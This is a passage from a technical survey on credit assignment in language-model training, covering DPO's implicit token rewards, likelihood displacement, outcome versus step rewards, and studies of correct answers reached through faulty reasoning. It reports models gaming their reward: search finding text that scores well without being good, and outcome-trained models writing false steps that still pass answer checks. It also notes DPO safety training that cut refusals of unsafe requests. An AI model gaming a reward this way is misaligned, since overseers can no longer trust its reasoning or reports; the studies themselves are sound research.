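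Rafailov and colleagues use an example to show that DPO can find faulty tokens in practice. They trained the open 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about an entry-level job offer of $38,000, changed it to mention a management position and an offer of $250,000, and computed the implicit reward of each token. The altered words got low rewards, while the rewards of the other tokens hardly changed. The researchers call this an encouraging early sign and ask for larger studies. The example is also an easy case, because comparing the summary with the post reveals the false words, whereas a wrong line in a derivation may look ordinary until someone redoes the calculation.

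They also used the trained model's probabilities to guide a search that extends several of the most likely partial summaries at once. With five candidates, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-approved ones rose by 10–15%. With more candidates, quality fell and the summaries became much longer. The implicit reward was useful for text close to what the model would have written anyway, but a wider search found text that scored well without being good.

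### What the theorem leaves open

DPO can represent the right credit for every token, but it may not learn it. The theorem describes a model that fits the preferences between all possible answers, whereas training uses a limited number of pairs. The loss for each pair depends only on the difference between the two answers' totals. To rank the 37.5 km/h solution above the 30 km/h one, a model can lower the probability of the wrong digit in step 3, of the final "30", or of a phrase that happens to occur in the rejected solution. These changes give the same loss if they produce the same totals. Rafailov and colleagues say that the training data determine how close the learned advantages come to the true ones.

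*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) suggests that ordinary DPO does not come very close to learning which step was wrong in mathematics problems. Lai and colleagues compared it with their own method, which trains on pairs of single steps, using 3,000 examples held back from training. Ordinary DPO's implicit reward was poor at telling preferred from rejected outputs, and the gap between the rewards for the two stayed small and stopped growing as training went on. They attribute this to DPO rejecting the whole of a wrong solution, including the correct steps before the first error, which often comes midway.

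The gains in problem-solving were correspondingly small. With 5,000 pairs, the accuracy of two Qwen2 models on MATH changed as follows:

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| 72 billion parameters | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

The test has 5,000 problems, so a single score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the results for the smaller model are largely inconclusive. Lai and colleagues did not examine the rewards of individual tokens. They infer from DPO's failure to rank the outputs that it failed to find the errors. The inference is reasonable, because a model that reliably penalised the faulty step would usually rank the pair correctly. But the experiment used few pairs and one recipe, and other recipes have done much better with feedback on whole solutions.

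### When the right answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen answer drops from −20 to −25 and that of the rejected answer from −20 to −35. The gap has grown by 10, as intended, but the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the chosen answer. Labeling the pairs with an automatic check of the final result adds to the pressure to widen the gap, because the check always ranks the right answer higher. In the Bradley–Terry model, only an infinite gap makes a preference certain, so widening the gap always lowers the loss.

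Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the probability of preferred answers likelihood displacement. They produced it with just one prompt and single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers also fell sharply on test data.

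The cause, according to Razin and colleagues, is that the two answers are too similar inside the model. A language model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by multiplying that vector with its internal state. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the state along the difference between their vectors. What the two words have in common largely cancels, and the rest can point towards a word with the opposite meaning. For longer answers, the researchers derive a similarity score,

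$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2,$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the chosen and the rejected answer. The derivation treats these states as freely adjustable, which they are not in a real network, but the score did identify the pairs that contributed most to displacement in real datasets.

Pairs that share their opening steps are the best kind for locating a mistake in reasoning, because the shared steps cancel. But these pairs are also likely to have high similarity scores, and so a high risk that the correct continuation loses probability along with the wrong one.

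Displacement is not always harmful. *From r to Q* offers an argument for why some of it should happen. Averaged over text that the reference model would write, the implicit reward equals

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi),$$

which is zero at the start and negative as soon as the policy changes. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first, so those answers resemble the text it writes, and their average implicit reward has to fall. This cannot be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models without such fine-tuning. What matters is where the lost probability goes. If it goes to other correct derivations, nothing is lost. In one experiment it went somewhere much worse: after DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

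### Keeping the right solution likely

The usual remedy is to reward the model directly for keeping the chosen answer likely. DPO-Positive, a variant from 2024, adds a penalty when the policy gives the chosen answer a lower probability than the reference model does. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use a simpler term, the average log-probability of the chosen answer's tokens:

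$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}.$$

They sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from Llama 2, a chat model with 70 billion parameters, and paired right solutions with wrong ones, ten pairs to a problem. A check of the final answer was the only feedback. After one round of training they could sample new solutions from the improved model and repeat the process. The results on GSM8K were:

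| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Ordinary DPO | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions, then ordinary DPO | 60.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions only | 65.2% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, one round | 73.1% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, four rounds | 81.6% |

The extra term raised the score by 11 points on the same pairs. Ordinary DPO had evidently not used all the information in feedback on whole solutions, so at least part of the weakness lies in the loss. The log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during training under ordinary DPO but rose with the extra term. Imitation alone made the rejected solutions more likely along with the chosen ones, and both became almost equally probable.

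*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the result by saying that ordinary DPO may learn to tell correct reasoning from incorrect without learning to produce correct reasoning. This explanation fits the falling probabilities, but Pang and colleagues did not test it separately.

The likelihood term pushes up every token of the chosen solution by the same amount, so it does not locate errors. It does affect shared openings: in the average-speed problem, steps 1 and 2 now get a small upward push instead of none, which is right for the plan in step 2. At the settings Pang and colleagues used, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO part starts with a coefficient of 0.05 per token, and in a solution of 100 tokens the likelihood term adds 0.01. Once the chosen solution leads by more than about 2.2 in implicit reward, the likelihood term is stronger, so late in training the method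 largely imitates correct solutions.

Developers still use this remedy. *TELLER* (2026), a method for linking table entries to the things they refer to, includes a likelihood term for the chosen reasoning. It also divides each log-probability by the length of the text, because plain sums can lead DPO to favor longer or shorter answers regardless of quality. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, removing pairs with high similarity scores prevented the damage more effectively than adding a likelihood term.

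### Written reasoning makes DPO more reliable

DPO can work better on longer answers, which suggests that its main problem is not the number of tokens one verdict has to cover. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained ten open models to translate questions into SQL, the language of database queries, and formed preference pairs by running the queries. When the models wrote only the query, about 44 tokens long in the training data, DPO lowered the accuracy of six. When they wrote out their reasoning first, about 400 tokens in all, DPO improved all ten by 0.8 to 4.5 points.

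Liu and colleagues examined one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in more detail. Without written reasoning, its accuracy rose early in DPO training and then fell, while the implicit reward it gave its own queries kept rising. The share of queries that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. In one failed query, the highest rewards went to a nonsensical token that had never appeared in the training data. This is nearly the opposite of the Reddit example, in which the implicit reward picked out the false words. Adding a likelihood term raised accuracy only 1.2 points above the model's level before DPO, so the remedy that worked on GSM8K was not enough here.

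With written reasoning, the implicit reward levelled off when accuracy did, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably. DPO also corrected more of the errors that involve several decisions. It fixed 32% of the mistakes in combining tables, compared with 16% without reasoning, though these figures are based on 56 and 77 cases.

The comparison is not entirely even, because before DPO the models with reasoning had been fine-tuned on 16 worked solutions per question, and the others on one query per question. Some of the models with reasoning also started DPO from a lower score, so they had more to regain. Still, the benefit persisted when a much weaker model wrote the worked solutions, so it did not depend on copying a strong one. Written reasoning plausibly helps because it contains intermediate decisions whose probabilities DPO can change and which, unlike whole queries,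 recur across problems. However, Liu and colleagues measured only how well the implicit reward ranks complete answers, so their study does not show that DPO identified the faulty steps.

### Learning a weight for each token

One response to DPO's uniform coefficients is to replace them. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, multiply each token's implicit reward $\hat r_t$ by a weight $c_t$ before adding up:

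$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in y_w} c_t \hat r_t - \sum_{t \in y_l} c_t \hat r_t\Big).$$

A small network computes each token's weight from the size of the token's implicit reward, positive or negative, and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. The network uses uncertainty because implicit rewards fluctuate more where many tokens are possible. The weights average 1 within each answer so that the network cannot lower the loss by shrinking them all. Training takes about 7% longer than ordinary DPO.

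The weights change throughout training because the tokens with the largest implicit rewards change too. Zhao and colleagues found that only 56% of the tokens in the top group early in ordinary DPO training were still there at the end. Token rewards measured at one point in training, like those shown by the coloured words in the Reddit example, can therefore look quite different a little later. Fixing the weights after a short warm-up gave only modest gains over DPO.

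Se-DPO is circular because it uses the implicit reward to decide which tokens matter, and DPO may have got that reward wrong. If a model has learned to penalise a harmless phrase, that phrase gets a large weight. Se-DPO also scales the weights separately in each answer, so the same token can count for more in one than in the other, and shared openings no longer cancel exactly.

Zhao and colleagues tested Se-DPO on general requests rather than sets of mathematical problems. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, judges preferred answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with Se-DPO to those of GPT-4 Turbo 50.6% of the time, compared with 40.8% when the model was trained with DPO. On MT-Bench, where a judge marks answers out of ten, the Se-DPO model scored 6.9 and the DPO model 8.2. A second version of the Se-DPO model, trained on preferences from a different automatic judge, scored 7.4, compared with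 8.0 for DPO. It scored above 9 for writing and the humanities but only 4.5 for reasoning, 4.6 for coding and 3.9 for mathematics. Zhao and colleagues do not break down DPO's scores by subject, so it is unclear whether the token weights caused the low marks.

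## Does a final score contain enough information to find the faulty step?

Trained critics and implicit rewards often fail to identify the faulty step. Either the algorithms make poor use of the final score, or the score contains too little information. Distinguishing these explanations requires separating bias from noise, because only noise averages out over many solutions.

### Right on average

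Giving every token the final score looks crude, but on average it produces the right update. Leaving the drift penalty aside, the objective $J$ is the average score. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, its gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla \pi(y|x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

This is the policy gradient theorem for a reward that arrives at the end. Every token has the same coefficient, the final score.

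To see what this does to a single token, average over everything the model might write after it. The final score then turns into the chance of success after the token, $V(s_{t+1})$. One can also subtract $V(s_t)$ without changing the average, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 and their gradients therefore add up to zero. The result is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

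Whole-trajectory credit and perfect credit for every token thus give the same update on average. With enough attempts at the average-speed problem, the good plan in step 2 becomes more likely and the error "30/15 = 3" becomes less likely, even though no one labels either one.

However, the update is correct only with respect to the score. The lucky solution that averages the two speeds still earns full marks, and more samples do not correct that. More generally, according to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcomes carry information about steps if the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome and no shortcut predicts it.

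### Why the noise grows with length

Suppose a solution consists of $T$ choices between two options, and the model picks each option with probability 0.5. Only one choice decides whether the answer is right. Each choice has its own parameter, and the gradient of its log-probability is +0.5 for one option and −0.5 for the other. Training uses the score minus its average, so a right answer gets +0.5 and a wrong one gets −0.5.

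For the decisive choice, the two signs always match. The product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the right option and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 for the wrong one, so every solution pushes the parameter in the right direction. For every other choice, the product is +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability. These pushes average to zero, but each adds a variance of 0.0625, which equals the square of the useful push. The noise variance in one solution is therefore $T-1$ times the squared signal. Averaging over $B$ solutions divides this variance by $B$, so noise and signal become equal at about 500 samples for a solution with 500 choices and about 30,000 for one with 30,000 choices. With the true advantages, the irrelevant choices would contribute exactly zero, so one sample would be enough.

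In a real model all tokens share the same parameters, but a similar limit applies. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the squared gradient of a token's log-probability averages at most $C$, the variance of the update from one solution is at most $C\,T$ (Wei, Pu and colleagues, *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, 2026). *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares the growth of variance with $T$ to a random walk and links high variance to sudden jumps in the size of the update, after which training collapses.

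For a batch of $B$ solutions, the expected squared error of the estimated gradient $\hat g_B$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_B - \nabla J\|^2 = \|\text{bias}\|^2 + \frac{\text{variance of one solution's update}}{B}.$$

Larger batches reduce variance but not bias, so they should favour GRPO over PPO with $\lambda$ below 1, where the critic's errors add bias. Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs. In Pendulum, a simulated control task, they compared GRPO without its scaling to the PPO variant that relied most on its critic. GRPO stayed ahead once batches reached 4 trajectories for episodes of 5 actions, 256 trajectories for 25 actions, and 65,536 trajectories for 200 actions. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, GRPO led that variant from 1,024 solutions per update, but PPO variants that relied less on the critic still tied with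 GRPO at the largest batch.

These thresholds depend on the critic's bias as well as on noise, and the tests increased batches in steps of four, so they do not measure how fast noise grows. The tests do support the distinction, because a method with no critic caught up once it had enough samples.

### Learning from totals when the data are fixed

An update that is right on average may still need an impractical number of samples. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) asked in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* how much more data a learner needs when only total rewards are available. In their setting, an older policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ has already produced $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, and the learner cannot collect more. Each step has a true reward $r^*(s_h,a_h)$, but the data contain only each trajectory's sum $R$.

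Their method looks for step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{\text{trajectories}} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2.$$

It then fills in the missing step rewards with $\hat r$ and runs any algorithm that expects them. The theorem limits the error this causes. If $J(\pi)$ is a policy's true average total and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the total that the fitted rewards predict, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

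$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. For a given error, the bound on the number of trajectories needed grows as $H^3$, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by eight. This is much slower than exponential growth.

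The coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ measures coverage, that is, how well the old data represent what the new policy does:

$$C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}}) = \max_{h,s,a}\ \frac{P_{\text{new}}(h,s,a)}{P_{\text{old}}(h,s,a)}.$$

Here $P_{\text{new}}(h,s,a)$ is the probability that the new policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there, and $P_{\text{old}}(h,s,a)$ is the same probability for the old policy. A coefficient of 10 means that the new policy makes any given move at most ten times as often as the old one.

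The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. If the fitted reward is 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at the next, the totals still match. A new policy might combine the steps differently and include only those whose fitted reward is too high.

The proof rules this out by looking at states that many trajectories pass through. What happens after such a state depends only on the state, so the data contain many combinations of routes to it and continuations from it. If the accumulated error differed between two common routes, the errors in the totals would differ too, and the fit would be poor. The accumulated error at a well-visited state must therefore be nearly the same for every common route. The new policy reaches the remaining, poorly fitted states at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as the old one. Everywhere else, the accumulated error depends almost entirely on the state,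 so the errors cancel in the new policy's totals as well.

The fitted rewards can still put the penalty at the wrong step, which is the same ambiguity as shaping in DPO. But shaping leaves every advantage unchanged, so a learner can choose the right actions without knowing the original step rewards. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step rewards work better in practice, the likely reason is a weakness in the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the totals.

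### When the state is the whole text

This conclusion depends on coverage, which is hard to achieve with language models. For example, an old policy might make 20 two-way choices at random, while the new policy always picks the first option. If the state records only how many choices have passed, the new policy makes each of its moves twice as often as the old one, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$. But the old policy produces the new policy's complete trajectory with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.

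In a language model the state is the whole text so far. The state before the last choice contains the 19 earlier choices, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is also $2^{20}$. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO that, at the level of tokens, their coverage measure essentially becomes coverage of whole trajectories. They expect their bounds to help more in fields such as robotics, where different routes can lead to the same state. Their proof compares accumulated errors at shared states, but two texts with different beginnings never reach the same state.

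The equivalence still holds because general guarantees for step rewards depend on the same coefficient. But if both guarantees require an exponential number of solutions, we can infer little about real training from their similarity. A network may in effect treat differently worded solutions as the same state, for instance once each includes the results 150 km and 4 hours, and the theorem does not cover that kind of generalisation.

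The step rewards in the theorem also differ from labels that mark individual steps as right or wrong, because they add up to the final score. When an automatic check scores the answer, these rewards can validly be zero at every step before the last, and seeing those zeros would not help find the faulty step. A label marking step 3 as wrong does provide that information, so the theorem cannot show that such labels are unnecessary.

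The result for preference pairs has an extra factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. When two answers have very different rewards, people almost always prefer the same one, so their choices provide little information about the size of the gap.

### Learning while exploring

PPO writes new solutions as it learns, whereas the theorem above assumes fixed data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to learners that explore. Their algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after roughly

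$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories, apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the number of candidate functions. That is about $H$ times the best comparable guarantee for step rewards. The coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ describes how well the best possible dataset could cover all the policies under consideration.

The algorithm chooses step rewards and values together, preferring the most optimistic combination that fits the totals so far. Then it follows the resulting policy for the first $h$ steps, hands over to a fixed policy for the rest, and repeats this for every $h$. An example from the paper explains why the rewards and values have to be chosen together. The first step is always the same, and the second offers options A and B:

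| | Step 1 | Step 2, A | Step 2, B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong fit | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

A learner that starts with the wrong fit chooses B and gets 0.39, exactly as predicted. It never tries A, so no amount of further data corrects the mistake. An optimistic learner tries A because it might be worth 0.40.

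Text generation fits the assumption of deterministic transitions, since appending a token leads to exactly one next state. Chen and colleagues have a simpler algorithm for this case, which needs only value functions and one new trajectory per round. But it still searches all candidate functions for the most optimistic one that fits, which PPO and GRPO do not do. Deterministic transitions don't make coverage easier. If the policies under consideration can write any of $2^{20}$ texts, no single dataset can cover all of them well, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is again about a million.

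### A problem in which the clues cancel

Chen and colleagues also constructed a problem in which step rewards are exponentially better. The learner picks a direction $a$ from a large set of unit vectors in $d$ dimensions and tries to match a hidden direction $v$ from the same set. There are two steps, with average rewards

$$r_1 = \tfrac13\big[1 + \langle a,v\rangle + \max(0,\langle a,v\rangle - b)\big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13\big[1 - \langle a,v\rangle\big].$$

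The inner product $\langle a,v\rangle$ is 1 for a perfect match and smaller the further apart the directions are. Step rewards work like "warmer" and "colder" in a children's game, and about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough. In the total, the two inner products cancel:

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac23 + \tfrac13\max(0,\langle a,v\rangle - b).$$

The set is chosen so that any two different directions have an inner product of at most $b$. With $b = 2/3$, the average total is 2/3 for every wrong direction and 7/9 for the right one. Because the average total doesn't show how close a wrong direction is to the right one, the learner has to try the directions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with $d$. For $d = 100$, the construction allows about 640 million directions, whereas $d^2$ is 10,000.

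This does not contradict the positive result, because $C_{\text{cov}}$ is exponentially large here. Mathematics training resembles the construction in giving no credit for near misses. A failed attempt at the average-speed problem gets 0 whether it contains one slip in division or is complete nonsense. But mathematics training has no hidden step rewards that cancel when the answer is checked. Unlike in the construction, a better plan still shows up indirectly, through a higher success rate.

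### Is there a general advantage of n/log n?

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, claims a more moderate but more general advantage for step labels. It concerns verifiers, models that judge whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer, and not policies that write solutions. For chains of $n$ steps, the claimed ratio between the numbers of examples needed with final-answer labels and with step labels is

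$$\frac{m_{\text{outcome}}}{m_{\text{step}}} = \Theta\Big(\frac{n}{\log n}\Big),$$

or about 6.7 for 20 steps. The condition is that different models can reach the same distribution of answers through different intermediate steps, which is plausible for language models. The intuition is reasonable too: a step label points to the error, while a verifier trained on final answers has to search for it.

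The proof does not establish the ratio. With $m$ examples of $n$ steps each, the main theorem gives an error of at most $D\,n\ln(m/n)/m$ for step labels and at least $D\,n\ln(m)/m$ for final-answer labels, where $D$ measures the complexity of the models. Both bounds contain the factor $n$, so for 20 steps and 100,000 examples they differ by a factor of about 1.4, not 6.7. In the longer appendix proof, Guo uses a weaker lower bound, which does not even show that step labels need fewer examples, but still asserts the large advantage. Guo also concedes that the bounds are uninformative at practical sizes, since $D$ is on the order of a billion for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

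The thesis has some experimental support. On MATH, with chains averaging 14.3 steps, a verifier needed 4.8 times as many examples with final-answer labels as with step labels to reach the same error. The formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after a correction for wrong labels. This is evidence that step labels save data when training a verifier, but results at one average length cannot show that the saving grows as $n/\log n$.

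### How much the starting model already covers

The exponential coverage coefficients come from policies that might write anything. Training with a drift penalty aims at a much closer target. With a score of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the exact solution of the shared objective multiplies the probability of every right solution by

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}} \;\le\; \frac1p,$$

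where $p$ is the reference model's chance of solving the problem. If it succeeds half the time, the ideal policy writes no solution more than twice as often as before, whether solutions have 500 tokens or 30,000. Jia and colleagues show that algorithms that distrust poorly covered predictions need good coverage only of the best policy, not of all policies. PPO and DPO are not the algorithms in that proof, although the drift penalty has a similar purpose.

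The starting model's success rate therefore matters more than length. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, the limit of $1/p$ is a million. A group of 16 attempts would almost always contain only failures, and GRPO gets no update from a group with equal scores. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the number of samples needed rises sharply when informative trajectories are rare.

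### Easy problems make the signal visible

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves what happens when only the final answer is rewarded in training a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each problem lists the links of two separate chains of $n$ points and names a starting point. The model has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point, and it may write down intermediate points first. It gets a reward of 1 for the correct end and no reward for the intermediate points.

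Suppose a fixed share $c$ of the training problems start within a few links of the end. Then the model learns to follow the chain link by link, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, in a training time of order

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

It also does so from starting points much further away than the easy ones. Now suppose that every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain from the end. For some constant $\kappa > 0$, the probabilities of the model's solutions then stay within $\varepsilon$ of where they began for any training time below

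$$\varepsilon^2 e^{\kappa n}.$$

On long problems, the reward is almost a coin toss, whatever the model does at any single step. This is because one jump to an unrelated point makes the model lose track of its chain, after which it reaches either end with equal probability. If each step had a 10% risk of such a jump, 73% of three-step attempts would avoid one, but only 0.5% of fifty-step attempts would.

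This theorem assumes exact average gradients, so the update is unbiased and free of noise, but it is still almost zero. This also limits the result that noise grows at most in proportion to trajectory length. To bound noise relative to the signal, Wei and colleagues had to assume that the average update does not shrink as trajectories get longer. With only hard problems, it can shrink exponentially.

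The proof covers a single-layer network with a simplified attention mechanism that is only partly trainable. It also assumes that the model is initially more likely to move forward than backward. The positive half also needs a restriction on problems of medium difficulty, which Ran-Milo and colleagues consider an artefact of the proof.

Their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct are closer to ordinary training. The model had to find the value of a variable in a system of equations, and the tests used problems at difficulty level 15:

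| Training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on easier problems worked better than training on the test level, even when the model never saw that level. The benefit remained in a separate comparison that kept the number of difficulty levels and the amount of training equal. Still, a model that solves half of the hard problems gets plenty of mixed results to learn from, so the failure here is much milder than in the theorem. Models trained only on very simple problems also failed at the hard level.

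## What do models learn when only the final answer is rewarded?

Outcome reward favours sound reasoning only because sound reasoning leads to right answers more often. A model could therefore learn to solve more problems while writing false steps. To find out whether it does, someone has to read the reasoning behind answers the automatic check accepted.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two approaches. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. In the outcome version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those with the right final answer, for up to five rounds. This model saw no human reasoning except five worked examples in the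 prompt. In the process version, the model imitated human-written solutions. Neither version used PPO or DPO, but the outcome version learned from the same kind of feedback, one verdict per solution.

On test problems, each model wrote 96 solutions and gave the most common answer. The two models were wrong about equally often. Human raters then checked 200 correctly answered problems per model for major mistakes, meaning false statements or steps that the model would have to undo to reach the solution. The outcome-trained model had made at least one major mistake in 19.8% of these problems, and the imitating model in 11.4%. One faulty solution was for a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. It correctly found six masks a day, then stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the number, which happened to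 give the right answer.

The raters often disagreed. Counting only mistakes that both raters saw, the outcome-trained model's rate is 7.9%; counting those that either saw, it is 31.7%. For the imitating model the range is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two overlap. But the gap was still there when a reward model helped to choose among the 96 solutions:

| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
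|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome check | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Scores of a reward model | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The last row is surprising because this reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right. Its predictions on partial solutions still matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a network than working out the final answer. Final-answer labels thus contained much of the information about steps, and a reward model trained on them extracted it better than direct training on the final-answer check did. The researchers warn that this may not hold in fields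 where wrong steps often lead to right answers.

### Right answers with faulty steps

On harder problems, the gap between right answers and sound reasoning can be much wider. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students grade solutions to 146 competition problems. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. The final answer was right for 117 problems, but the reasoning was sound for only 58. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. The graders required every step to follow from the problem and the earlier steps, so a solution failed if the model spotted a pattern in small cases and guessed the general rule, even if the rule was true.

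Other counts of right answers with faulty reasoning are far lower. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers and right reasoning almost always coincided on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, though the judge was a language model with access to reference solutions. *ContextRL* (2026) trained a model on questions about images and text, and 8.9% of the roughly 230,000 responses in one pass through the data had a right answer but faulty reasoning.

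The error rate also depends on whether one counts steps or whole solutions. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) examined a model that had learned logic problems from final answers alone. In 1,768 correctly answered attempts, 94.6% of the asserted steps were logically valid, compared with 98.2% for a model trained on correct proofs. The solutions contained about 50 asserted steps each, so the average one had between two and three invalid steps. Many of these solutions might fail by the standard of Uesato and colleagues, where one major mistake is enough. However, the final answer did follow from earlier statements in 89.4% of the solutions.

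Models also make such errors without outcome reward. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models purely by imitation on synthetic word problems whose every step a program can check. All the training solutions were valid and needed at most 15 operations. On problems with 23 operations, the model still answered 58% correctly, but 31.6% of those right answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of the invalid solutions had correct arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. Models can therefore reach right answers through faulty reasoning just because a problem is harder than those they trained on, so we can't tell how many such cases outcome reward caused by counting them after training.

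### Does outcome reward make reasoning sounder?

That question calls for a comparison with the same model before training. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, made one and reached a favourable conclusion. They also give a theoretical argument for GRPO. Let $q$ be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, $a$ the chance that a sound solution ends in the right answer, $b$ the same chance for a flawed one, and $s$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages are

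$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-q)(a-b)}{s}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{flawed}] = -\frac{q\,(a-b)}{s}.$$

When $a$ is larger than $b$, sound reasoning gains on average and flawed reasoning loses. With $q = 0.3$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, the average is about +1.0 for sound reasoning and about −0.4 for flawed reasoning.

Although the averages do not show it, every solution with a right answer in this example gets +1.2, whether or not its reasoning is sound. Sound solutions with right answers make up 27% of all attempts, and flawed ones make up 14%. The ideal policy under the shared objective preserves the relative odds of equally scored solutions, so even if it always answered this problem correctly, about a third of its answers would rest on flawed reasoning. That share can fall only if the flawed method lowers the model's reward on other problems, as averaging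 the two speeds would on most trips. Wen and colleagues expect $b$ to fall during training, but their theorem does not prove that it will, and they acknowledge that a model's biases can make flawed reasoning succeed often enough to be reinforced.

Their experiments start from a common measure, Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts has the right answer. If $C$ of $G$ sampled solutions are right, the estimate is

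$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-C}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}.$$

CoT-Pass@K replaces $C$ with the number of solutions in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model to check the reasoning in each solution several times, and they reviewed some of the results by hand.

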